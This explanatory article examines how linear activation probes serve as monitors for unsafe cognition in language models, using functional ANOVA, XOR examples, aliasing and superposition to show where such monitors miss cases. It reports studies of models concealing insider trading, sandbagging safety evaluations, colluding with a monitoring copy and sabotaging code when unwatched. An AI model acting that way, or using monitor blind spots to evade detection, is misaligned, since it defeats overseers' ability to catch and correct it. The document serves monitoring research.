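# Feature interactions and the limits of linear probes as monitors for unsafe cognition in AI models

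## What a linear probe is and how it is used as a monitor

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a single score as a weighted sum of the numbers inside a running neural network. Researchers first used probes to learn what a network represents at each stage of its processing. Developers of large language models now also use them as monitors that flag unsafe requests, reasoning or actions while a model works. The most ambitious aim is to detect unsafe cognition, meaning internal processing that matters for safety, such as knowingly stating a falsehood or pursuing a hidden goal. Such processing may not show in the text the model produces.

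### Activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each token it holds a long vector of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes input from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back. The vector is therefore just the running sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Some parts of each layer also copy information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the end of a sentence can carry facts about the whole sentence.

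An activation is the vector at one layer and one token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many probing experiments, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 coordinates. A 500-token reply therefore produces 40,000 activations, or about 328 million numbers.

Researchers look for features in a model's activations. Features are properties of the input or of the model's processing that the activations represent, such as "this statement is false". Researchers often look for a feature along a direction, a fixed vector in activation space. Projecting an activation onto that direction gives one number, which may track how strongly the feature is present. A single coordinate of the residual stream need not mean anything because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behaviour.

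### The weighted sum

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe as a tool for studying what the middle layers of a network do. Its score for an activation z is

s = w₀ + w·z = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

where d is the number of coordinates, w is a list of d weights and w₀ is a constant. Suppose that activations had only three coordinates, and that a probe had the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant −1. The activation (1.5, 0.5, 2) then scores −1 + 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The activation (0.5, 1, 2) scores −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. If the alarm goes off above 2, the first activation triggers it and the second does not.

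Raising the first coordinate by 1 adds 2 to the score, whatever the other two coordinates are. The activations that score exactly at the alarm threshold always form a flat surface that divides activation space in two.

### How developers fit a probe

To fit a probe, a developer chooses its weights using examples with known answers. In the OpenAI study *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used, among other data, 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for harassment, violence and other restricted content. They ran a version of GPT-4o on the passages, saved the activations at several layers, and fitted a logistic regression at each of those layers.

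Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2.5 means about 92%. It then searches for the weights that make the known labels most probable. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by accident, so developers usually add a penalty on large weights.

Researchers choose which layer to probe by trial and error. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about three quarters of the way through the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after repeatedly fitting probes on part of their data and checking them on the rest. Their probes are meant to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice.

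To get one number for a whole conversation, the developer must also pool over its tokens. The simplest choice is to use the last token alone. Averaging over all tokens takes in the whole conversation, but one dangerous sentence in a long harmless text may barely change the average. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but then a single alarming word can set off the monitor. McKenzie and colleagues compared these options with the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens, and with two kinds of weighted average in which the activations determine how much each token counts. The weighted averages and the plain average did best, and the last token did consistently badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. By contrast, Tillman and Mossing found that the last token worked best for judging whether a film review was positive.

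Pooling also affects whether the whole monitor is linear. A mean-pooled probe is still a weighted sum of activations, because the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation. If the monitor instead takes the maximum score, or an average whose weights depend on the activations, each token's score is still a weighted sum but the pooled score is not. In the monitoring literature, "linear probe" often refers to all of these.

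### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

To turn scores into alarms, a developer scores conversations known to be harmless and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them, often 1%, scores above it. That share is the false-positive rate. The share of dangerous cases that score above the threshold is the recall, or true-positive rate.

The false-positive rate has to be low because dangerous conversations are rare. If 100 out of a million conversations are dangerous, a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable.

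A threshold's false-positive rate also holds only for text similar to the text used to set it. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) set a mean-pooled probe's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and measured 3.9% on their test data. When they set it for 5%, they measured 19%.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose that two dangerous conversations score 2.5 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 1, 0 and −1. The dangerous conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one dangerous and one safe conversation, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

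An AUROC of 0.5 means that the score ranks cases no better than chance. An AUROC of 0.2 means that the score tends to rank safe conversations above dangerous ones, which is worse for a safety monitor than random scores. The score still contains a lot of information, and reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.8. A developer with labelled cases can make that correction, but a monitor in use has no labels to reveal the problem.

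A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the threshold that matters. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 on data quite unlike the data they were fitted on, yet the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language model they tested as a monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe could still serve as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a check that uses more compute.

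### Why a direction might be enough

It is not obvious that something as complicated as deception should show up in a weighted sum, and the reason to expect it is the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the term's current popularity to a 2022 paper, whose version of the hypothesis was that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. An older example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the network had a direction for gender.

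The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, has a lot of support and is very hard to refute. A developer needs to know that one particular feature lies along a direction in one particular model, which neither version establishes. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it names the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

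A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Researchers fitted linear probes to a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The model had the information needed to determine a stone's colour, but colour depends on both whether the stone belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is.

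Still, there is some support for the hope that unsafe cognition is linear. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work that found a "truth direction", with which a simple linear probe separated true from false statements across a range of topics. Lee and colleagues list further studies that report directions for deception, sycophancy and harmful behaviour. The architecture is another reason for this hope, because every layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map, so later layers can use a fact if it is in a form that a linear map can pick out. If a model's later processing depends on whether a statement is false, a linear probe may be able to detect that too.

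That argument is only suggestive, because the layers then process what they pick out nonlinearly. Storing a feature linearly is also different from being able to recover it linearly, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats the two as separate parts of the hypothesis. In practice, many researchers take linearity as a working assumption and judge it by the probe's test results.

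### Why developers want probes

The main attraction of probes is that they need little computation. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a text monitor with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, while their attention-weighted probe needs about 16,000 because the main model has already computed the activations. Guan and colleagues put the ratio at about 760,000 for a different pair of monitors. The text monitor was slightly more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.982 for the best probe. Probes lose their computational advantage if the developer has to run a separate model just to obtain the activations.

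Another hope is that probes can detect what the output does not show. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a text monitor can read it, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and future models may not write any. Tillman and Mossing also worry that when a model is used to monitor itself, the monitoring prompt might trigger collusion between the two copies. A plain probe requires no extra run of the model, so there is no monitoring prompt to act as a trigger.

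*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that use activations from a model's original run with monitors that use activations the same model produces on a paraphrased or reformatted copy of the transcript. In the test cases, the model wrote no reasoning and changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a document. The original activations gave a consistent but small benefit, adding at most 0.014 to AUROC over the strongest alternative. The benefit was more noticeable when a paraphrase changed what the model did. These monitors were more flexible than linear probes, so the limits of a weighted sum do not explain the small gain. For this kind of behaviour, saving compute is a better-established reason to use activations than privileged access to the model's computation. The result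 might differ for a well-hidden goal, which the experiment did not include.

### Detecting deception with a weighted sum

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to catch unsafe cognition with a linear probe, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They tried two simple datasets for fitting the probes. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic situations in which Llama-3.3-70B behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading while acting as a trading agent, or by deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

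The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. This is a strong result for a weighted sum fitted on toy examples. But the chat used to set the threshold was not about deception, so the 1% rate is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag an honest conversation about lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that the probe sometimes responded to the topic of deception when there was no intent to deceive. They called the approach promising but its current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

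A model that discusses a lie and a model that tells one may share a topic. They differ in how the topic combines with other signals, such as whether the statement is false and whether the model presents it as true. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which adds a fixed number of points for each signal. It therefore can't represent an interaction, the statistical term for when the effect of one signal depends on another.

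## Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

Suppose a monitor has to catch a model giving answers it knows are wrong. Users put claims to the model, which knows whether each claim is true and either affirms or denies it. Let a be true when the claim is false, and let b be true when the model denies the claim. The model lies when it affirms a false claim or denies a true one, so an answer is a lie when exactly one of a and b is true, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of a and b. If half of the claims are false, and the model denies half of the false claims and half of the true ones, then neither a nor b alone gives any information about whether the answer is a lie.

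Most real cases are less extreme, and a signal has both an effect of its own and one that depends on other signals. Statisticians separate the two with the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. It splits a function of several variables into main effects, which each depend on one variable, and interactions, which each depend on two or more variables and cannot be written as a sum of functions of fewer variables.

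### The formula

The decomposition goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, as Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) recount in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*. It applies to any function g of d independent inputs, provided that g has a finite variance. Write E[g] for the average of g over all inputs, and E[g | x₁] for its average over the other inputs at a given value of x₁. Then

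g(x) = g₀ + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + g₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

where

g₀ = E[g]

gᵢ(xᵢ) = E[g | xᵢ] − g₀

gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[g | xᵢ, xⱼ] − gᵢ(xᵢ) − gⱼ(xⱼ) − g₀

and so on for larger groups. To get the term for any group of variables, average g over all the other variables and subtract the terms for every smaller group inside it. There are 2^d terms in total, counting the constant.

Without a further rule, the same function can be split in many ways. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which equals −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2). The main effect of x₁ is positive in the first form and negative in the second. The function can also be written as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, a form with no main effects.

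The split is unique if each term averages to zero over each of its own variables, whatever the values of the others. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both average zero, 2x₁ + x₁x₂ splits into a main effect, 2x₁, and an interaction, x₁x₂. Treating the whole function as one interaction, x₁(x₂ + 2), would break the rule because it averages to 2x₁ over x₂. Märtens and Yau (2020) point out in *Neural Decomposition* that without such constraints, an interaction term in a neural network can absorb variation that a main effect could have explained.

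The averages depend on how the inputs are distributed, so the split does too. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1. The interaction in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ then accounts for a third of the function's variance if both inputs average 0, all of it if both average −1, and only 0.5% if both average 9. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) conclude that effects only make sense together with a data distribution. For a monitor, this means a change in what users ask can turn a rule that was mostly main effects into one that is mostly interaction.

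### Variance shares and mean dimension

When the inputs are independent, the terms of the decomposition are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of g. Each term's share of that variance is called a Sobol' index. An input's first-order index is the share of its main effect, and its total index also includes the share of every interaction that involves it. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) interprets the first-order index as the fraction of the variance that disappears, on average, once an observer learns that input, and the total index as the fraction that remains once the observer knows all the other inputs.

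A standard test case is the Ishigami function,

g(x) = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

with each input spread evenly between −π and π. Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, list its variance shares: 31% for the main effect of x₁, 44% for the main effect of x₂, and 24% for the interaction between x₁ and x₃. The first-order index of x₃ is zero, because sin x₁ is negative as often as it is positive, so the effect of x₃ averages out. Its total index is 24%. Someone who studied x₃ alone would conclude, wrongly, that it was irrelevant.

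The mean dimension summarizes the split as the average number of variables per term, weighted by each term's share of the variance. It equals the sum of the total indices. A function with no interactions has a mean dimension of 1, while the Ishigami function has a mean dimension of 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.24.

*Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) estimates mean dimensions from 1.35 to 1.92 for a neural-network classifier with ten classes. Since an interaction involves at least two variables, interactions' total share of the variance can't exceed the mean dimension minus 1. Main effects therefore explain at least 65% of the variance at 1.35, but could explain as little as 8% at 1.92. Hahn and colleagues point out that these estimates come from sampling each input independently, which ignores the correlations between pixels in real images.

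The share of variance that main effects explain also varies widely between tasks. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) decomposed the outputs of several trained models. Main effects explained essentially all the variance for a mushroom classifier, where odour alone is highly informative, but only 0.3% for a model that classifies poker hands. This is expected, since the value of a seven depends on the other four cards.

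### Additive functions and linear functions

A function with no interactions is additive, meaning it is a sum of functions of single variables. A linear function is a special case in which each of those functions is a straight line. A linear probe therefore cannot represent interactions or curved main effects.

The Ishigami function shows how severe the second limitation can be. An additive function can capture both main effects, which account for 76% of the variance. The best linear function captures none of the main effect of x₂, because sin² x₂ is symmetric around zero and the best straight line through it is flat. It captures only about 61% of the main effect of x₁, because that effect is a sine wave. In total, it captures about 19% of the variance.

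A monitor could fail in a similar way. Suppose that one direction in activation space tracks how confident a model sounds, and that both extreme confidence and extreme hesitation are warning signs. A linear probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it can't flag both extremes without also flagging the middle, even though there is no interaction. An interaction is therefore only one possible explanation when a linear probe fails. A second-order probe that does better is not enough to show an interaction if its score includes squares of coordinates as well as products of different ones, because the squares alone could explain the improvement.

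Whether something counts as an interaction can even depend on the choice of axes. The product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction when x₁ and x₂ are independent and average zero. But

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

so along the two diagonal directions it is a sum of two curved main effects. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, and neither description is more correct than the other. A linear probe misses the product under both, because rotating the axes turns a linear function into another linear function. A claim about interactions between features, by contrast, has to name the features.

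### Correlated inputs

Hoeffding's result requires independent inputs, but activations are not independent, because the same text affects thousands of coordinates at once and features of text tend to occur together. In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker generalised the decomposition to dependent inputs by weakening the zero-mean conditions. An interaction between x₁ and x₂ must still be uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone, but the main effects may now be correlated with each other.

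Il Idrissi and colleagues proved that this kind of decomposition exists and is unique if no group of inputs exactly determines another and if, roughly, the dependence between groups is not too close to perfect. Activations may well violate both conditions, at least approximately, when one feature nearly always accompanies another.

Even when the decomposition is unique, a main effect can have more variance than the whole function if the inputs are correlated. Take x₁ + x₂, where each input has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is −0.8. The two inputs mostly cancel, so the sum has a variance of only 0.4. Each main effect has a variance of 1, which is 250% of the total, and a negative covariance term offsets the excess. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, describe the classical indices as difficult to interpret when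 inputs are dependent.

Total indices can also be misleading. If two coordinates are exact copies, each one determines the other, so both have a total index of zero even if the function relies on them heavily. Hahn and colleagues discuss an alternative index, which replaces a coordinate with a value drawn independently of the rest. It is zero only when the function ignores that coordinate, but computing it requires evaluating the function on combinations of values that may never occur in real data.

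For these reasons, the two examples below use independent features. They show what goes wrong in the simplest case, and their percentages are not estimates for real activations.

### AND: a large interaction that may do no harm

Many dangers require two features together. For example, a request might be dangerous only if it asks for a method and shows an intent to hurt someone. Let a and b be two such features, independent and each true with probability p. If true is 1 and false is 0, the product ab is 1 only when both features are true.

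The average of ab is p². When a is true, the average is p, and when a is false, it is 0, so the main effect of a is p(a − p). The main effect of b has the same form. What remains is the interaction:

ab = p² + p(a − p) + p(b − p) + (a − p)(b − p)

At p = 0.5, the terms for the four combinations are:

| a | b | Constant | Main effect of a | Main effect of b | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
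| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

The interaction in AND is positive when a and b agree and negative when they differ. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the interaction in OR is the same except for its sign, so AND and OR are both XOR plus main effects.

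Since a − p has a variance of p(1 − p), each main effect has a variance of p³(1 − p), and the interaction has a variance of p²(1 − p)². The interaction's share of the total is therefore

p²(1 − p)² / [2p³(1 − p) + p²(1 − p)²] = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The interaction's share of the variance is 33% at p = 0.5, 82% at p = 0.1 and 98% at p = 0.01. When both features are rare, either one alone predicts danger poorly. At p = 0.01, learning that a is true raises the chance of danger from 0.01% to 1%, which is still very unlikely. Real monitors work at the low end of this range because dangerous conversations are rare.

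A linear probe can classify every case correctly even when the interaction accounts for 98% of the variance. The sum a + b equals 2 when both features are true and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the two groups at any value of p. The variance share measures how badly a sum reproduces the values 0 and 1, but a monitor only needs the dangerous cases to score highest.

*Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2019) studies functions that depend on their inputs only through one or a few weighted sums. A linear probe has this form, with a single weighted sum. Its score has a mean dimension of 1, but applying a threshold to turn the score into a yes-or-no alarm can make the mean dimension grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of inputs. For 8,192 independent normal inputs with equal weights and a threshold in the middle, the mean dimension is about 81.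 If the output instead changes smoothly with the score, as a logistic probability does, the mean dimension stays bounded as d grows. An alarm can therefore have large interactions even though the score behind it has none, so measuring interactions in a yes-or-no label is a poor way to decide whether a linear probe can predict that label.

The perfect result for AND depends on the features being all-or-nothing, and graded features can cause errors here too. If a can reach 2 while b is absent, the sum is also 2, and the alarm goes off without b. Raising the threshold would prevent this but miss the ordinary dangerous cases.

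### XOR: an interaction that no sum can handle

For XOR, no threshold on an additive score f₁(a) + f₂(b) separates the dangerous combinations from the safe ones, even with perfectly clean features. The scores of the two dangerous combinations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1), and so do the scores of the two safe combinations, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The dangerous combinations therefore can't both score above the safe ones. This holds for curved functions as well as straight lines, so making the probe's main effects more flexible does not help. If the four combinations are equally common, the best possible threshold gets three of them right.

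The problem is harder to spot when the combinations are not equally common. Return to the model that affirms or denies claims. Half of the claims are false, and the model denies a fraction q of them regardless of whether they are true. XOR can be written as a + b − 2ab, and averaging over b gives

E[a XOR b | a] = q + (1 − 2q)a

so the main effect of a has a slope of 1 − 2q. The main effect of b is zero, since half of the claims are false whether or not the model denies them. Half of all answers are lies whatever the value of q, so the total variance is always 1/4. The main effect of a accounts for (1 − 2q)² of it, and the interaction for the rest.

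The last column below gives the AUROC of a probe that simply scores a, that is, one that detects false claims.

| Share of denials, q | Slope for a | Share of main effect | Share of interaction | AUROC of scoring a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 64% | 36% | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 64% | 36% | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

If the model affirms every claim, lying just means affirming a false claim, and the interaction disappears. A probe for false claims then looks like a perfect lie detector. If the model denies every claim, the same probe is always wrong. At q = 0.1, the probe's 90% accuracy might look acceptable even though it is wrong about every denial.

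### Aliasing

Statisticians face this problem when they plan experiments. Testing every combination of many factors is expensive, so they often test only some, and then they can't tell certain effects apart. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines confounding as losing the ability to estimate some effects or interactions.

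*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a floor wax experiment with five factors, each set at a low or high level. A full experiment would need 32 runs, but this one uses only eight. In those eight runs, emulsifier Q is high exactly when two other factors, the additive and emulsifier P, are both high or both low. If the wax is better when emulsifier Q is high, the cause could be emulsifier Q itself or the way the additive and emulsifier P combine, and repeating the same eight runs would not show which.

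Holding a factor constant is the extreme case of confounding. Suppose each feature is coded as −1 or +1, and the interaction between a and b is their product. If b is −1 in every example, the product is always −a, so the interaction is just the main effect of a with its sign flipped. This happens when a developer fits a lie detector only on affirmations, where "the claim is false" and "exactly one of a and b is true" agree on every example. An experimenter chooses which effects to confound and lists them, but a developer who collects text for a probe usually has no such list, because nobody knows every feature that the text holds constant.

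Ferrere and colleagues work out the general case for inputs that take a limited number of values. If some combinations never occur, the decomposition is no longer unique, and main effects can represent what would otherwise be an interaction. In one of their tests with five variables, they made the third an exact copy of the second and held the fifth at 1. Their method left the third and fifth out of the decomposition, since their separate effects couldn't be determined from the data. They stress that this problem comes from the data and would affect any similar decomposition. It also complicates their result on the mushroom dataset, which has 8,124 examples out of about 10¹⁴ possible combinations. Main effects may be enough there partly because most combinations are missing.

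Leaving even one combination out of the fitting data can hide an interaction. Suppose the lie detector's fitting data contain true claims that the model affirms, false claims that it affirms and false claims that it denies, but no true claims that it denies. The score a − b is 0, 1 and 0 in these three cases, which matches the labels exactly. Denying a true claim is also a lie, but its score is −1, the lowest of the four. A test on held-out examples from the same source would still show perfect accuracy.

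When several decompositions fit equally well, Ferrere and colleagues choose the simplest, which means using main effects before interactions. This is reasonable for explaining a model on the data at hand. A linear probe has to make the same choice because it can only use main effects. Using one as a monitor therefore assumes that feature combinations missing from the fitting data follow the same sum of main effects, and the fitting data provide no evidence for or against that assumption.

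### Where an interaction can sit

So far a and b have been the inputs to the probe, but a real probe takes activations as its input. Three relationships might therefore contain an interaction, each with different consequences for a monitor.

In the simplest case, each concept adds a fixed vector to the activation, whatever else is present. A false claim adds one vector and a denial adds another. With an interaction, some combinations of concepts also add a vector of their own. This can help a linear probe. If the model has computed a XOR b and stored the result along a separate direction, as some language models do with XORs, a weighted sum can pick out that direction and detect every lie.

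A linear probe's success depends on how the unsafe label relates to the activations. If the activations contain only a and b, along two directions, the label is an XOR of two projections and a linear probe must fail. If the activations also contain the XOR along its own direction, the label is linear in the activations even though it is a pure interaction of the two concepts. The definition of lying is the same in both models, so a developer can't tell from the concepts alone which case applies.

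Behaviour can also depend on combinations of internal features. A model might sabotage a piece of code only if it has a hidden goal and believes that nobody will check the code. A probe at an early layer may find only the goal and the belief separately, but later layers may combine them into a single feature for the decision to sabotage, which a linear probe can read. Evidence that a model acts on combinations of features is therefore not evidence that linear probes fail on it. For instance, the mean dimensions of the image classifier describe how its outputs depend on its pixels, not what a probe on its middle layers could detect. Interactions can still mislead researchers, however. If a researcher removes the belief that nobody will check from a model with no hidden goal, the model's behaviour will not change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the belief never matters.

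### Why a probe misses a case

Suppose a linear probe misses the lies in which the model denies a true claim. One possible cause is the probe's form, since no weighted sum of a and b can represent their XOR, even when the activations contain both and the fitting data include all four combinations. In that case the probe will do badly even on its fitting data, which makes the problem relatively easy to notice. A second-order probe can solve it by including the product ab.

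The linear probe's failure may also come from its fitting data. If the model affirmed every claim in those data, a second-order probe will do no better. Because b is always 0, the product ab is always 0 too. The usual penalty on large weights will keep the weight on ab at zero, and the second-order probe will learn to detect false claims, just as the linear probe did. The ambiguity is much greater in real activations. An activation with 8,192 coordinates has about 33.6 million squares and products of pairs, while the OpenAI study of restricted content had only 2,610 labelled passages. An enormous number of second-order scores would fit those labels perfectly but disagree on other passages. Adding the missing denials to the data helps. But if the model has not stored the XOR along a separate direction, a linear probe still can't compute it from a and b, and the developer will need both better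 data and a more flexible probe.

The activations may also lack the necessary information. Suppose the probe takes its input from the last token of the user's claim, before the model has computed whether to affirm or deny it. The activation may show that the claim is false, but it contains no information about what the model will answer. If half of all answers are denials, no probe of any kind can use that activation to predict the answer better than chance. The developer has to use a later token, a different layer, or some other source of evidence.

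A more expressive probe removes only the limit imposed by the probe's form. A developer can test for this limit by fitting a linear and a second-order probe on data that contain all four combinations in equal numbers. If only the second-order probe succeeds, the linear form was too restrictive. If both succeed, the problem was in the original data. If both fail, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that neither probe can extract from the available examples.

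## Why a linearly stored concept may need a nonlinear readout

In the lie detector example, the dangerous condition was a combination of two features. A linear probe can also fail on a concept that is a single feature with its own direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens when a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

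In the linear model, the activation is y = Wz, so each concept i adds a fixed vector, scaled by a strength zᵢ that is zero when the concept is absent. If these vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as concepts, a linear map can recover every strength exactly. When there are more concepts than dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the vectors have to overlap and many different sets of strengths produce the same activation. A nonlinear method may still find the right set if only a few concepts are active at a time.

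### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose that concepts 1, 2 and 3 add the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Their strengths lie between 0 and 1, and at most two of them are active at once. The activation is then

y₁ = z₁ − z₃

y₂ = z₂ − z₃

A monitor should raise an alarm when z₁ is above 0.5. The developer fits it on activations in which concepts 1 and 2 occur together, or concepts 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. On these data, a monitor that raises an alarm when y₁ is above 0.5 makes no errors. With concepts 1 and 2, y₁ equals z₁. With concepts 2 and 3, y₁ is never above zero, so the monitor correctly raises no alarm, since concept 1 is absent.

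When concepts 1 and 3 occur together, the score is z₁ − z₃, so concept 3 cancels part of concept 1. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses 75% of the cases it should catch.

| Active concepts | Strengths (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Activation (y₁, y₂) | Linear score, y₁ | max(0, y₁, y₁ − y₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.6 | 0 |
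| 1 and 3 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The rule in the last column recovers z₁ exactly for all three pairs. When concept 3 is absent, y₁ equals z₁. When concept 2 is absent, y₂ equals −z₃, so subtracting y₂ from y₁ adds z₃ back and gives z₁. The boundary z₁ = 0.5 is flat in concept space, but in activation space it runs straight down to the point (0.5, 0) and then turns by 45 degrees.

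The correct readout therefore involves an interaction between the activation's coordinates. If y₁ is 0.5, lowering y₂ from 0 to −0.5 raises z₁ from 0.5 to 1. If y₁ is −0.5, the same change leaves z₁ at 0. No sum of separate functions of y₁ and y₂ can reproduce z₁, even though the label is a pure main effect of one concept.

Adding the missing pair to the fitting data would not solve the problem. The three vectors add up to zero, so the weights any linear score gives the three concepts also add up to zero. A linear score therefore cannot give concept 1 a positive weight and ignore the other two. If the model had a third dimension and stored each concept on its own axis, a correct linear probe would exist. The original data would still not be enough to identify the correct probe, because z₁ − c·z₃ fits them perfectly for any positive c. Adding the missing pair would then help.

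Barin Pacela and colleagues analyse the same situation with slightly different vectors. When the three directions are 120 degrees apart, their formula implies that the probe misses half of the cases it should catch, again with no false alarms. *Beyond Decodability*, a study of vision models, proves that linear representations make perfect generalisation to new combinations of concepts possible with very little training data. But the example shows that this can't be true of linear probes in general once the concepts' directions overlap.

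### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

Barin Pacela and colleagues consider a more realistic case than three concepts in two dimensions, with a million concepts and 100 active at a time. They report that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

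If m is the number of concepts and k is the number active at once, the two figures are

k ln(m/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920

(k²/ln k) ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 ≈ 20,000

Each formula gives the required width only up to a constant factor, which the calculation sets to 1. For nonlinear recovery, experiments by Barin Pacela and colleagues suggest a constant of about 2, which raises the requirement to about 1,840 dimensions, still well below 4,096. The constant for linear recovery is unknown.

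The linear formula comes from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, which proves it by counting overlaps. If the space is too narrow, any large enough group of concepts contains two that interfere, so the probe for one responds to the other. At least one concept therefore gets interference from 2k others. For at least k of those, the interference has the same sign, so an input in which exactly those k concepts are active produces a large error.

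The theorem is not useful for the example of a million concepts, because it applies only when the permitted error is more than k^1.5 × √5/√m. That is about 2.2 here, while the strengths only range from −1 to 1. A second theorem covers concepts that are simply present or absent, but its proof relies on the same lemma, whose conditions also fail at this size. The paper's recipe for a width that is certainly sufficient gives about 2.2 million dimensions for a permitted error of 0.5, which is more than the million needed to give each concept its own dimension. The figure of 20,000 is therefore an extrapolation from a growth rate, and the real requirement could be quite different.

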